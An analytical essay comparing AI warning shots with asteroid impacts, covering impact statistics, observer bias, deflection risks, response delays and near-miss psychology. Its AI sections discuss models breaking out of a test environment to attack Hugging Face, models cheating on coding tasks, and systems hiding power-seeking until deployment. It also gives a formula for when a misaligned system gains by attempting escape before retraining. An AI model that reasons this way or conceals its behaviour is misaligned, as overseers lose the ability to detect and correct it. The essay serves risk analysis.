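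| A hazard that does not react to defence | Yes | No: attackers adapt, and AI systems may too | Whether a policy goes on working |
| No profit in the hazard | Yes | No: companies sell the systems that may be dangerous | Who opposes a policy |
| No rivals racing to produce it | Yes | No | Whether anyone can afford to stop |
| A known remedy | Partly: one method has worked on one asteroid | For some faults, but not for a system more capable than its operators | Whether attention has a plan to adopt |
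| Decades of lead time | Usually, though a large comet might give less than a year | Unknown | Whether a slow response is good enough |

Asteroids are the easier case in every row. The differences in profit and rivalry are obvious, but the others need some explanation.

Astronomers can usually project an asteroid's orbit for a century or two. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, expects a survey to give several decades of warning, because a dangerous object normally passes the Earth many times before it hits. Officials can therefore agree in advance how seriously to take an alarm. The Torino scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999, grades objects from 0 to 10 by their chance of impact and the damage they would do. Under the definitions reproduced in *Security, policy, and legal challenges of planetary defense* (Johnson, 2025), level 3 means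 at least a 1 per cent chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, and it merits officials' attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 in January 2025. Two astronomers with the same observations should arrive at nearly the same grade, but two AI researchers who read the same alarming transcript have no calculation to settle what danger it points to.

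Lead time matters because the effect of a deflection grows over time. A push that changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second moves it about 300 km in a year, but about 6,300 km, roughly the Earth's radius, in twenty years. The real shift can be larger, because the push also changes how long the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun. With enough warning, a gentle push can prevent all of the damage. Morrison considers this unique among natural hazards, since preparing for an earthquake only reduces the harm it does.

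A remedy also requires understanding what went wrong. In 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaky coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts this with AI developers, who typically respond to strange behaviour by retraining the system until the behaviour is rare. This overstates the difference for ordinary faults, because investigators can often reconstruct which tools an AI agent used and in what order. The contrast is fairer for the greater danger, where the most important question is why the system pursued the goal it did.

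### From small impacts to large ones

Small impacts are informative about large ones because the same process produces asteroids of every size. Boslough (2024), in *The threat from cosmic flotsam*, explains that when a large asteroid breaks up, its fragments have more total surface than the original, so together they are more likely to collide again and break into still smaller pieces. Over billions of years this has produced a regular size-frequency distribution, the relation between how large events of one kind are and how often they happen. For impacts it is close to a power law, so each tenfold increase in energy divides the frequency by about the same factor.

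Brown, Spalding and colleagues (2002), in *The flux of small near-Earth objects colliding with the Earth*, measured the lower part of this distribution. They used American military satellites, which detect the flashes of small asteroids exploding in the atmosphere. *Small Near-Earth Asteroids as a Source of Meteorites* (2015) gives the resulting formula as

N = 3.7 × E^(−0.9)

where N is the average number of impacts a year with an energy of at least E kilotons of TNT. For a 500-kiloton explosion like the one over Chelyabinsk, 500 to the power 0.9 is about 269, so N is 3.7/269, or 0.014 a year. That is one such event every 73 years. For 10 megatons, within the range of estimates for the explosion that flattened the forest at Tunguska in Siberia in 1908, the same calculation gives one event every 1,080 years. Flashes that hurt nobody thus provide an estimate for an explosion that could destroy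 a city.

The estimate depends heavily on the exponent. *A 500-kiloton airburst over Chelyabinsk and an enhanced hazard from small impactors* (Brown, Assink and colleagues, 2013) analysed 58 explosions of more than a kiloton over about twenty years and found a shallower slope, with N = 3.31 × E^(−0.68). Silber, ReVelle and colleagues (2009) had found an even shallower slope, N = 4.5 × E^(−0.6), in old recordings of infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear. The next table compares the average intervals the three formulas give. The last two columns extend the formulas beyond the events they are based on.

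| Record | At least 1 kiloton | At least 500 kilotons | At least 10 megatons | At least 180 megatons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites (2002) | 3.7 a year | 73 years | 1,080 years | 14,000 years |
| Infrasound (2009) | 4.5 a year | 9 years | 56 years | 310 years |
| Satellites and infrasound (2013) | 3.3 a year | 21 years | 160 years | 1,100 years |

The three records give nearly the same intervals for small explosions, but at 10 megatons the longest interval is 19 times the shortest. This is because a difference of 0.3 in the exponent doubles the ratio between intervals with each tenfold increase in energy.

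The last column shows how wrong an extrapolation can be. An asteroid 140 metres across would release about 180 megatons if it had the density of ordinary rock and arrived at 20 km a second. *Planetary Defence*, a chapter in a book on space, puts the interval between impacts of at least that size at about 30,000 years. The 2002 formula comes within a factor of about two of that figure, but the 2013 formula makes such impacts nearly thirty times too frequent. Brown and colleagues did warn in the 2013 paper that the excess of larger explosions rested on single events, and they suggested that asteroids between 10 and 50 metres across may not follow the same power law as the rest. The record of small explosions alone could not have shown where the formula stopped working. Astronomers know because they can also count large asteroids through telescopes.

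Impact records and telescope surveys still disagree about how often small asteroids hit the Earth. Chow and Brown (2025), in *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, found that 14 objects roughly 10 metres across had hit in thirty years, or one every two to three years, while telescope surveys imply one every 20 to 40 years. They looked for signs that a larger body had recently broken up near the Earth and found none. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, put the observed rate at between 2 and 21 times the modelled one and suggested that comets might explain part of the gap. So what is probably the best-measured catastrophic risk is still uncertain by about a factor of ten.

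Planetary defence can tolerate this uncertainty because it doesn't depend on the average impact rate. As Morrison points out, surveys aim to find each asteroid and calculate whether it will hit. The small impacts showed that a search was worthwhile, and the search then produced a list of individual asteroids to use in place of statistical estimates.

### Why AI has no such curve

No comparable curve is known for AI or other new technologies, and probably no one could draw one yet. Researchers would need a common scale of severity. Asteroid impacts can be ranked by energy, but there is no agreed way to rank a chatbot that encourages a suicide against an AI agent that breaks into a company's network. Researchers would also need to know what share of incidents they were missing. The satellites and infrasound stations in the 2013 study covered about 80 per cent of the Earth on average, which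 made it possible to correct for the rest. Nobody knows what share of AI incidents companies notice, or what share of those they disclose.

A more basic difficulty is that the technology changes while researchers are counting incidents, whereas the population of asteroids will be much the same next century as it is now. Suppose that in one year AI systems cause 100 incidents costing at least $1 million, ten costing at least $10 million and one costing at least $100 million. These figures follow a power law with an exponent of 1, which would imply a $1 billion incident every ten years and a $1 trillion incident every 10,000 years. If new models reduced the exponent to 0.7 and left the number of million-dollar incidents unchanged, a $1 trillion incident would be expected about every 160 years. Nobody could detect that change from a few months of small incidents.

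The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the stronger claim that the harm from an AI system need not grow in proportion to its capability. A system a tenth of the way to superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as an animal a tenth of the way to being human does not travel a tenth of the way to the Moon. If so, incidents could stay small while the danger grew, and even a complete record of them would be a poor guide to what more capable systems might do.

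This is logically right, but harm from asteroids isn't proportional to their energy either. According to Morrison, the atmosphere prevents most damage below a few megatons, while somewhere between 100,000 and a million megatons, dust from the impact would begin to ruin harvests worldwide. He puts the combined hazard from all smaller impacts at between a tenth and a hundredth of the hazard from these global ones, although the smaller impacts are far more frequent. So a lack of proportion doesn't by itself make small events useless as warnings. Physicists can estimate the energy at which harm jumps because they can model blast waves and dust. AI researchers have no such model, and they disagree about whether there is a jump. The claim therefore undermines confident forecasts of safety based on minor incidents, but it doesn't establish that a catastrophe would come without serious incidents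 first.

### Records kept by survivors

If a catastrophe leaves no survivors, nobody can record it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people who estimate the risk of such events from their own past will therefore tend to underestimate it.

To see how, imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth, each with a 50 per cent chance of a huge impact in some long period, and suppose that intelligent life later appears on only a tenth of those that are hit. About 500 planets escape and 500 are hit, of which 50 end up with observers. So observers live on 550 planets, and only 50 of them, or 9 per cent, find a huge impact in their past. If they take that figure as the risk, they underestimate it by a factor of more than five. In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance that observers exist after one, the share of observers who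 find one in their record is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

As Q approaches zero, so does this share, whatever the value of P.

Critics object that survivors can also treat their own existence as evidence. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could never have observed the alternative. The same reasoning applies to planets. Suppose observers never appear after an impact, and compare two universes of 1,000 planets each. If half the planets are hit in the first and 1 per cent in the second, the first has 500 planets with observers and the second has 990. Observers who count their existence as evidence should therefore shift their odds towards the safer universe by a factor of about two. An outside astronomer who checked one planet and found that it had escaped impact would make the same shift, so the bias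 disappears. Observers underestimate the risk only if they take their existence for granted and then estimate the risk directly from the record. Philosophers still disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence, so the objection is strong but not conclusive.

The dispute matters little in practice for asteroids, because huge impacts on the Moon leave craters whether or not anyone on Earth survives, and telescopes can count objects that haven't hit anything yet. The Moon is only a rough check on small impacts, since Cheng and Scolnic found that different lunar records disagree by two orders of magnitude. There is no equivalent record for nuclear war or AI. Records of small incidents are useful here because those incidents don't kill the people who count them, so the records are free of this bias. On either view, a few years of advanced AI without a catastrophe are weak evidence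 of safety because the period is so short.

### The deflection dilemma

Preparing for an impact can itself create a danger, because technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one towards it. The idea goes back at least to a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro made it well known in 1994, briefly in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* and at greater length in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*.

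Sagan and Ostro put the natural risk of an impact that would disrupt civilisation at one in a few thousand per century. They weighed this against the risk that someone would deliberately misuse deflection technology. Moving a harmless asteroid onto a collision course is harder than moving a dangerous one off it, but not, they judged, by orders of magnitude. They calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could direct one known asteroid, 1991 OA, at the Earth in 2070. Few of the asteroids then known would have been suitable, but a full survey would list about 2,000 large ones, and an attacker might then need only a few years to find a suitable one and redirect it. They pointed out that rulers willing to destroy even their own people, such as Hitler, had already controlled modern states. They advised carrying out the survey but building no deflection system until astronomers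 found an asteroid on course to hit, because there would probably still be decades to act.

If the natural risk is 1 in 5,000 per century and a deflection system would remove all of it, the system does more harm than good once it adds a risk of misuse above 1 in 5,000. Astronomers have since ruled out about 95 per cent of the large asteroids as threats for the next century. If the remaining 5 per cent carry 5 per cent of the original risk, the risk from asteroids falls to about 1 in 100,000. The survey has therefore weakened the case for a standing defence against large asteroids, because a much smaller risk of misuse would now outweigh the benefit.

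Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, replies in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* that hardly anyone would want such a weapon. An asteroid is indiscriminate and works only once. It also takes months or years to arrive and is hard to hide, so the intended victims could deflect it. Anyone able to move one could build nuclear or biological weapons more cheaply. Founders Pledge concedes that the risk might grow if people settle other planets, because an attacker there would not share the consequences.

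Founders Pledge also argues that aiming an asteroid is much harder than deflecting one, because a defender can send it anywhere except into the Earth. The DART test supports this. Stevenson, in *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence*, notes that the collision alone was expected to change the orbital period of Dimorphos by about seven minutes, but material thrown off the surface raised the change to 33. An unexpected change like this would help a defender but would probably make an attacker miss. The argument is weaker for the nuclear method that Sagan and Ostro thought prudent, in which operators steer an asteroid with a series of small explosions and measure its path after each one. A state that had mastered this method would have much of the control it needed to aim an asteroid.

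Marks objects to waiting because it would leave the world with no defence against the large, late-discovered comets he worries about most. Sagan and Ostro had concluded that a defence against such comets was probably unaffordable and would create even less acceptable risks. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, takes a position between the two. According to Stevenson, he thinks planetary defence is worth the risk provided that a consortium of leading states controls it. Governments have gone somewhat further than Sagan and Ostro advised by testing a method of deflection, but they have not put nuclear interceptors on standby. That seems a reasonable compromise, because a spacecraft that rams an asteroid adds little to states' existing means of mass destruction.

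Sagan and Ostro also feared that frightened voters would demand defences against threats that did not exist, because a good survey would find thousands of asteroids passing closer than the Moon before it found one about to hit. The problem is more direct with AI. In a scenario from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies then insist on the freedom to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. The proposed defence is a more capable version of the technology that caused the alarm, so the warning could speed up the development of dangerous AI.

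### What carries over

The asteroid case shows that governments can prepare for a catastrophe nobody alive has seen, using small events and calculation. Asteroid flashes became evidence because instruments recorded them continuously, in a common unit and with a known rate of omission. AI incidents could become better evidence if they were recorded in the same way. Even if nobody can extrapolate from them to a catastrophe, a consistent record would at least show whether similar failures were becoming more frequent or more serious.

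The asteroid record does not support the expectation that AI incidents will probably lead to readiness. It is also weaker evidence than it seems that governments will do worse with AI, even though they took eighteen years to fund a cheap asteroid survey that no industry opposed. A slow, inexpensive response may have been roughly proportionate to the danger. Sagan and Ostro estimated that impacts killed about 3,000 people a year as a long-run average, when smoking was killing about 3 million a year, and the next large impact was probably many thousands of years away. Governments could react faster to AI incidents, which are more frequent, affect more people and involve companies that governments already deal with. The asteroid record can't show how much faster, because a delay of a few decades was unlikely to matter for that hazard.

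## Whether smaller incidents come before the catastrophe, and early enough

Nobody knows whether smaller AI incidents would come before a catastrophe, or how long before. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, treats these as separate tests. A useful event has to be both likely and timely, meaning that it happens while people can still prevent the worst.

Many people expect smaller AI incidents to come before a catastrophe, and early enough for societies to prepare. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic study of the race to build human-level AI, describes a common prediction that a limited disaster will serve as a "Chernobyl moment" and turn the competitors towards safety.

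### Why smaller incidents are likely

The simplest reason to expect smaller incidents is that companies release AI systems gradually and in large numbers. Suppose a system does something seriously harmful in one task out of a million. A test of 10,000 tasks would probably miss the fault, but if customers give the system ten million tasks a day, it will cause about ten incidents daily. In reply to Kokotajlo's question *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, one commenter predicted this pattern, with AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting, all at a low rate but with "periodic high-profile blow-ups".

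People misusing AI also cause incidents. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* cites a hacking campaign carried out mostly by an AI agent, which the AI developer Anthropic partly disrupted in 2025, and a breach of nine Mexican government agencies by attackers using AI coding agents. Hackers were attacking essential services before they had such tools. They cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and in 2021 a ransomware attack led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline to stop delivering fuel to the south-eastern United States. According to the essay, it is practically certain that the next attack on critical infrastructure will involve AI. Such an attack would be good evidence of what criminals and hostile states can do with AI, but much weaker evidence that an AI system might seize power for itself.

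For that danger, the most relevant warning would be a failed attempt. AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might be able to break into a data centre but misjudge what keeping control of it would take. Another reply to Kokotajlo described a hypothetical system that tries to take over the world and unplugs the machine it is running on, because its model of the world doesn't include itself. A system that gave almost no weight to the future might also act at once, however poor its chances.

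Even a system that plans well could have a reason to act early. Developers often retrain and replace their models, so a system whose goals differ from theirs may lose those goals if it waits. Suppose an attempt to escape human control would succeed with probability p now and with a higher probability q later, and that s is the probability that the system survives until then with its goals unchanged. If the system can make only one attempt and nothing matters to it except success by its present goals, acting now is better when

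p > s × q

If p is 1 per cent and q is 50 per cent, acting now is better only if s is below 2 per cent. If p is 10 per cent instead, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. Retraining therefore gives the weakest systems little reason to act early unless they are almost certain to be replaced. It gives a stronger reason to systems that already have a fair chance of success, whose attempts people would least want to rely on for a warning. The calculation leaves out other options, such as bargaining with developers or waiting in the expectation that a successor will have similar goals.

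Clumsy attempts are therefore more likely to come from systems that misjudge their chances of success than from systems that judge them correctly. Such attempts are still a real possibility, because a system can be dangerous in one respect long before it reasons well in every other.

### Why the most dangerous system may give no warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that smaller failures happen. The online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists several, including an OpenAI model that hacked its way to victory in a security contest and Anthropic models that cheated on coding problems. But they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They argue that a system able to kill everyone would not reveal itself by mistake, through a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment.

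Any disaster people survive will therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a terrorist who tricks an AI system into ignoring its safeguards. AI companies might reply that the trick worked only because the system was too stupid to notice it, and that the remedy is to build a more intelligent system.

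Their claim is almost true by definition for a system that cannot fail. It is less informative about earlier systems, some of which might be able to cause alarm but not to take over. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that very few systems would fall into this range, because weaker systems could not do enough damage to frighten people and stronger ones would succeed if they attempted a takeover. He also thought that systems within the range would probably recognise their position and wait. He gave only about a 5 per cent chance to the exception he found most plausible, in which a system with little to gain from waiting gambles on an attempt that will almost certainly fail.

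The reply that predicted embezzling AI employees raised the question of whether the same was true of human beings. It clearly isn't, because many people are capable of killing others and hardly anyone could take over a country. The range between being able to do something alarming and being able to take over looks narrow only if nothing short of an attempted takeover counts as alarming. Kokotajlo's demanding definition of a warning shot made the range look narrow in much the same way. If credible evidence is enough for a warning shot, an AI agent that steals money and conceals the theft could provide it.

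Yet even this more hopeful reply gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI systems would all want to take over, in which case the only frightening event anyone saw would be a failed takeover. It rated another outcome as much more likely, in which developers gradually eliminate the other failures and are left with systems that are both patient and treacherous. The earlier incidents would then serve as a warning only to the extent that people were willing to generalise from them. Both sides therefore accept that the final danger may not resemble the earlier failures, and they disagree mainly about how much those failures would reveal.

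### Early warnings and missing ones

Carlsmith makes two arguments about timing, neither of which assumes a superintelligence that never errs. The first is that early warnings are valuable because they come from systems that are easier to control and leave more time to respond. An AI agent that lies to its operators or acquires resources without permission gives tangible evidence that the methods used to train it have not worked. The second is that if highly capable agents arrive soon after the first significant warnings, much of that evidence will come too late to affect research or policy, which is one reason he worries about very rapid progress.

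The most useful warnings can't come until AI systems reach a certain level of ability. Carlsmith is especially concerned about systems that behave well during training and testing while planning to seek power once deployed. To do this, a system must understand the difference between a test and real use, and have some model of itself and its testers. A weak system may therefore be safe to study but unable to show the behaviour that matters most. Carlsmith did not count false statements by GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as a warning of this kind.

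Carlsmith also argues that warnings may become rarer as systems become more capable, even if the systems are no safer. A more capable system can better predict what its operators are looking for and which attempts to gain power they would detect, so it can avoid those attempts. Developers might then conclude that they had solved the earlier problems, or that those problems had come from the earlier systems' lack of intelligence.

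For example, suppose an older model would seize unauthorised resources in 100 out of a million tasks if it expected to succeed, and that it misjudges the chance of detection in half of those cases. Its operators see 50 incidents. They would see only five from a newer model that has the same tendency but misjudges five cases in 100. They would also see five from a newer model that would seize resources in only 10 tasks out of a million and misjudges half of them. Incidents fall by 90 per cent in both cases, but only the second newer model is safer. To tell the two apart, investigators would need evidence that doesn't depend on the system making a mistake, such as findings from an examination of its internal workings.

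The period of visible failures could also be very short. Carlsmith points out that the understanding a system needs to see the benefits of power may be closely related to the understanding it needs to see the consequences of getting caught. If so, the two could develop almost together, even if AI progress as a whole were gradual. Gradual progress may therefore give less warning than people often assume. This has not been shown, though, and training could easily produce systems that act on an opportunity without considering who is watching.

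### What the incidents of 2026 settle

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing on hacking tasks had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, describes the breach as serious, but with limited immediate consequences, and notes that many people called it a warning shot. OpenAI has used the phrase too, according to Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*.

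The attack shows that smaller failures do occur. It is also evidence against the idea that almost any system able to cause alarm could also take over. These models were capable enough to break into a real company, but Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before learning where it came from. So a model can be capable enough to frighten people without being capable enough to defeat them. The attack doesn't show how much more capable a model would have to be to do that, or how soon new models will reach that level.

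Observers disagree more about what the attack reveals about power-seeking. Some described it as the first real case of humans losing control of an AI system. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, rejected that description in remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She attributed the models' behaviour to a faulty reward function, the rule that scores a system's success, because OpenAI had directed them to perform the task and given them access to the tools. In Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argued that OpenAI's warnings about its technology also advertise how powerful it is, to investors among others.

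Thickstun's criticism applies more to the publicity than to the evidence, since Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI explained it. Khlaaf's criticism is more important. Breaking into a company to improve a test score doesn't show that an agent seeks power for its own sake. But an agent can behave dangerously without such a motive, because it can seek access or resources as a means to a goal that people gave it. The attack is good evidence that agents sometimes pursue assigned goals by means nobody authorised, but weak evidence about whether a more capable agent would conceal such behaviour and wait.

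No one can yet say whether the warning came early, either. If such incidents become less frequent in the next few years, Carlsmith's argument gives a reason not to take the decline as proof of safety.

### How much lead time a slow response uses up

The time to prevent a catastrophe may run out long before anyone notices the catastrophe. If a government came to depend on an unsafe system that it could no longer replace, its citizens might live comfortably for years after it was too late to prevent the harm.

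Nobody can calculate that date, but it is possible to estimate how much AI systems would change during a slow response. One common measure is the length of task they can complete, expressed as the time the task would take a skilled person. Several estimates published in 2026, including those of the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, have this length doubling about every four months. If the doubling time is d months and a response takes T months, task length grows in the meantime by a factor of

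2^(T/d)

If a response takes two years, the length of the tasks that systems can complete doubles six times in the meantime, growing by a factor of 64. If the systems in the incident could complete eight-hour tasks, those in use when the response was ready could complete 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work. Officials would be applying rules designed for the older systems to the newer ones.

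This factor measures task length, not danger. Danger might hardly change over that period, or it might rise sharply once systems gained a particular ability.

Past responses to warnings and disasters took between five months and nine years. The next table applies these delays to AI. It includes a doubling time of eight months to show how much the result depends on the trend.

| Event and response | Delay | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 8 months |
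|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl accident to the convention on early notification | 5 months | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Discovery of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol | 28 months | 128 times | 11 times |
| COVID-19 emergency declaration to the Pandemic Agreement | 64 months | About 66,000 times | 256 times |
| Asteroid 1989 FC to NASA's survey goal | 9 years | About 130 million times | About 12,000 times |

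The largest figure would turn a one-hour task into one that takes a person more than 15,000 years. No one has good reason to expect the trend to continue that far, so the figure is not a forecast. The lower rows mean only that by the time a response at the pace of the asteroid survey arrived, today's measurements would no longer be useful for judging AI. The delays listed are also somewhat too short, because they end when governments or agencies adopted a measure, and carrying it out took longer.

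Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare the usual interval between important changes to deployed AI systems with the time institutions need to assess a change and respond adequately. If the interval is shorter, safeguards lag behind. They acknowledge that institutions learned to manage the hazards of aviation and nuclear energy, but point out that institutions can improve and still fall behind.

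Safeguards can still work despite a lag. Sienicki and Sienicki note that existing restrictions may already cover a new system, and that developers can postpone deploying it until better restrictions are ready. Some responses are also fast. Carlsmith, crediting Garfinkel, observes that a company can quickly decide to recall a product. The factor of 64 assumes that AI development continues at the same rate throughout the two years. If a quick temporary measure lengthened the doubling time to twelve months, the factor would be only 4. Slowing development early can therefore help more than perfecting later rules.

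An incident can also reduce the time left to prepare for a catastrophe. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers a severe pandemic that someone creates with the help of AI. Governments would be busy dealing with the disease, while AI development might continue with little interruption. By the time governments could turn to AI policy, it might be too late to prevent something worse.

Competition could have a similar effect. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a disaster costs the leading developer and its rival the same amount. That cost cancels out when they compare leading with following, so learning that it is higher than they thought gives neither a reason to slow down. A developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's may even speed up. The result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and a warning can still work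 in the model if it leads governments to impose liability on developers or make them share their gains.

More lead time would help but would not guarantee a response. Carlsmith compares AI with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue reached senior levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. He recognises that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its source, which could make governments act faster. But governments had several decades of warning about climate change, and many of those with the power to act on it had reasons not to.

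## How people read a near miss

An early incident is useful only if people read it as a sign of danger, and near misses are especially easy to read as a sign of safety. Suppose a hurricane heads for a town and turns away a few hours before landfall. One resident concludes that the town nearly flooded and buys insurance. Her neighbour, who has now been through three such storms without damage, concludes that the town is safe and cancels his policy.

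### Experiments on near misses

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that hearing about near misses pushes people towards the neighbour's reaction. In their first experiment, participants imagined they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to insure it against floods. About 100 people took part, according to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011). Some were MBA students and others had a particular interest in risk. One group learned nothing about earlier near misses, another learned of one in the previous year, and a third of one in each of the past three seasons.

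People who knew of near misses were less likely to buy insurance. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports the same result for specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters as for the general public.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked people whether they would evacuate before a hurricane, and varied the stated probability that it would cause damage. Near misses still strongly affected their answers. This is the better evidence of a mistake, because someone who already knows the chance of damage from this storm learns little from having been lucky in the last one. Some participants may have distrusted the stated figure, or assumed that a house that survived one storm would survive another. The researchers think people mistake good luck for resilience.

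*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) showed that a near miss can also make people more careful. People who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, among people with varying levels of expertise.

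*Close encounters*, a later paper by Dillon, calls a near miss "resilient" when people take it as proof that they were safe, and "vulnerable" when they take it as proof that they were exposed. Dillon thinks this reading changes how bad people feel the consequences would be, but not their estimate of the probability. Similarly, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* that a near miss without visible damage did not change people's appetite for risk but made them more optimistic in general, which helped to explain why they took fewer precautions. The effect disappeared when the description of the near miss included some obvious harm. If the problem is a feeling of safety, repeating the statistics may do little to correct it.

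Wording is only part of the explanation, because people also differ in how they tend to read near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 respondents, that measures this tendency. Scores predicted how people would respond to a hypothetical near miss.

### Near misses outside the laboratory

Most of the research on how people respond to near misses uses imagined scenarios, and the evidence from real near misses is less clear. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman therefore goes too far when he writes in AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, that the research is "unequivocal" and that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

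de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, had the luck to be interviewing people while a near miss was under way. Over five days in 2019, as Dorian threatened Florida, they surveyed 871 residents of areas that might flood. The storm never made landfall there. Several months later 255 of the same households answered again, and they were less worried about flooding than they had been during the threat.

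This fits the experiments but hardly confirms them. Almost anyone worries less once a hurricane has passed, whether or not they have become complacent. To detect complacency, the researchers would have needed to know how worried the residents were before Dorian formed. The sample was also unusual, since only 12 per cent of the people contacted responded and about half of those who did were 65 or over.

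After a near miss, people can see less risk and still plan to take more precautions. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* reports that residents thought the risk was lower after the fire, but their intentions to take nine kinds of protective action rose. Both changes could be reasonable. A fire that burns the vegetation around a town removes some of the fuel for the next one, and it gives people a clear idea of what to do about their own gutters and trees. The residents may not have acted on their intentions, but a poll showing that concern fell after an incident doesn't prove that people prepared less.

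### What a near miss should change

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a system is fragile or robust, and the chances of each kind of year are as follows.

| Event in one year | If the system is fragile | If the system is robust |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 10% | 1% |
| Near miss | 30% | 10% |
| Neither | 60% | 89% |

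The engineer starts with a 20 per cent belief that the system is fragile, and then there is a near miss. By Bayes' rule,

P(fragile | near miss) = (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.06 / 0.14 ≈ 0.43

Her belief should rise to about 43 per cent, because near misses are three times as likely in a fragile system as in a robust one.

Her manager starts with the same belief but records only that there was no disaster. The chance of that is 0.90 in a fragile system and 0.99 in a robust one, so

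P(fragile | no disaster) = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.18 / 0.972 ≈ 0.185

His belief falls to about 18.5 per cent. His arithmetic and observation are correct, but he went wrong by recording the year as a success and ignoring the rest of what he knew. Psychologists call a related habit outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988) studied it in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by asking people to rate medical decisions and gambles made by others. The raters learned the outcomes, although they understood that they already had all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

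Repetition drives the two observers further apart. If every year brings another near miss, and each one is independent given the true state of the system, their beliefs develop like this:

| Years, each with a near miss | Engineer's belief that the system is fragile | Manager's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 69% | 17% |
| 3 | 87% | 16% |
| 5 | 98% | 13% |

After five years the engineer is almost certain of the danger that the manager has nearly stopped considering.

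Sometimes, however, a near miss should reassure people. Suppose a robust system produces a near miss in 20 per cent of years, because its safeguards keep catching faults, and a fragile one in only 10 per cent, because its faults tend to become disasters. A near miss should then lower the engineer's estimate of the chance that the system is fragile from 20 to about 11 per cent. The right reading depends on whether the disaster was prevented by luck or by something that would work again. A roof's survival in a hurricane season is evidence of its strength only if a hurricane hit it.

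One incident can also be evidence about several things. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's success in containing them was a reason to trust its defences somewhat more, but the break-in was also a reason to trust the models less. Summing up the episode as "it held" or "it almost failed" leaves out one of these conclusions.

### How NASA came to accept a warning sign

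The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers already knew the rings were vulnerable. They had first found erosion on one after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and it recurred on later flights.

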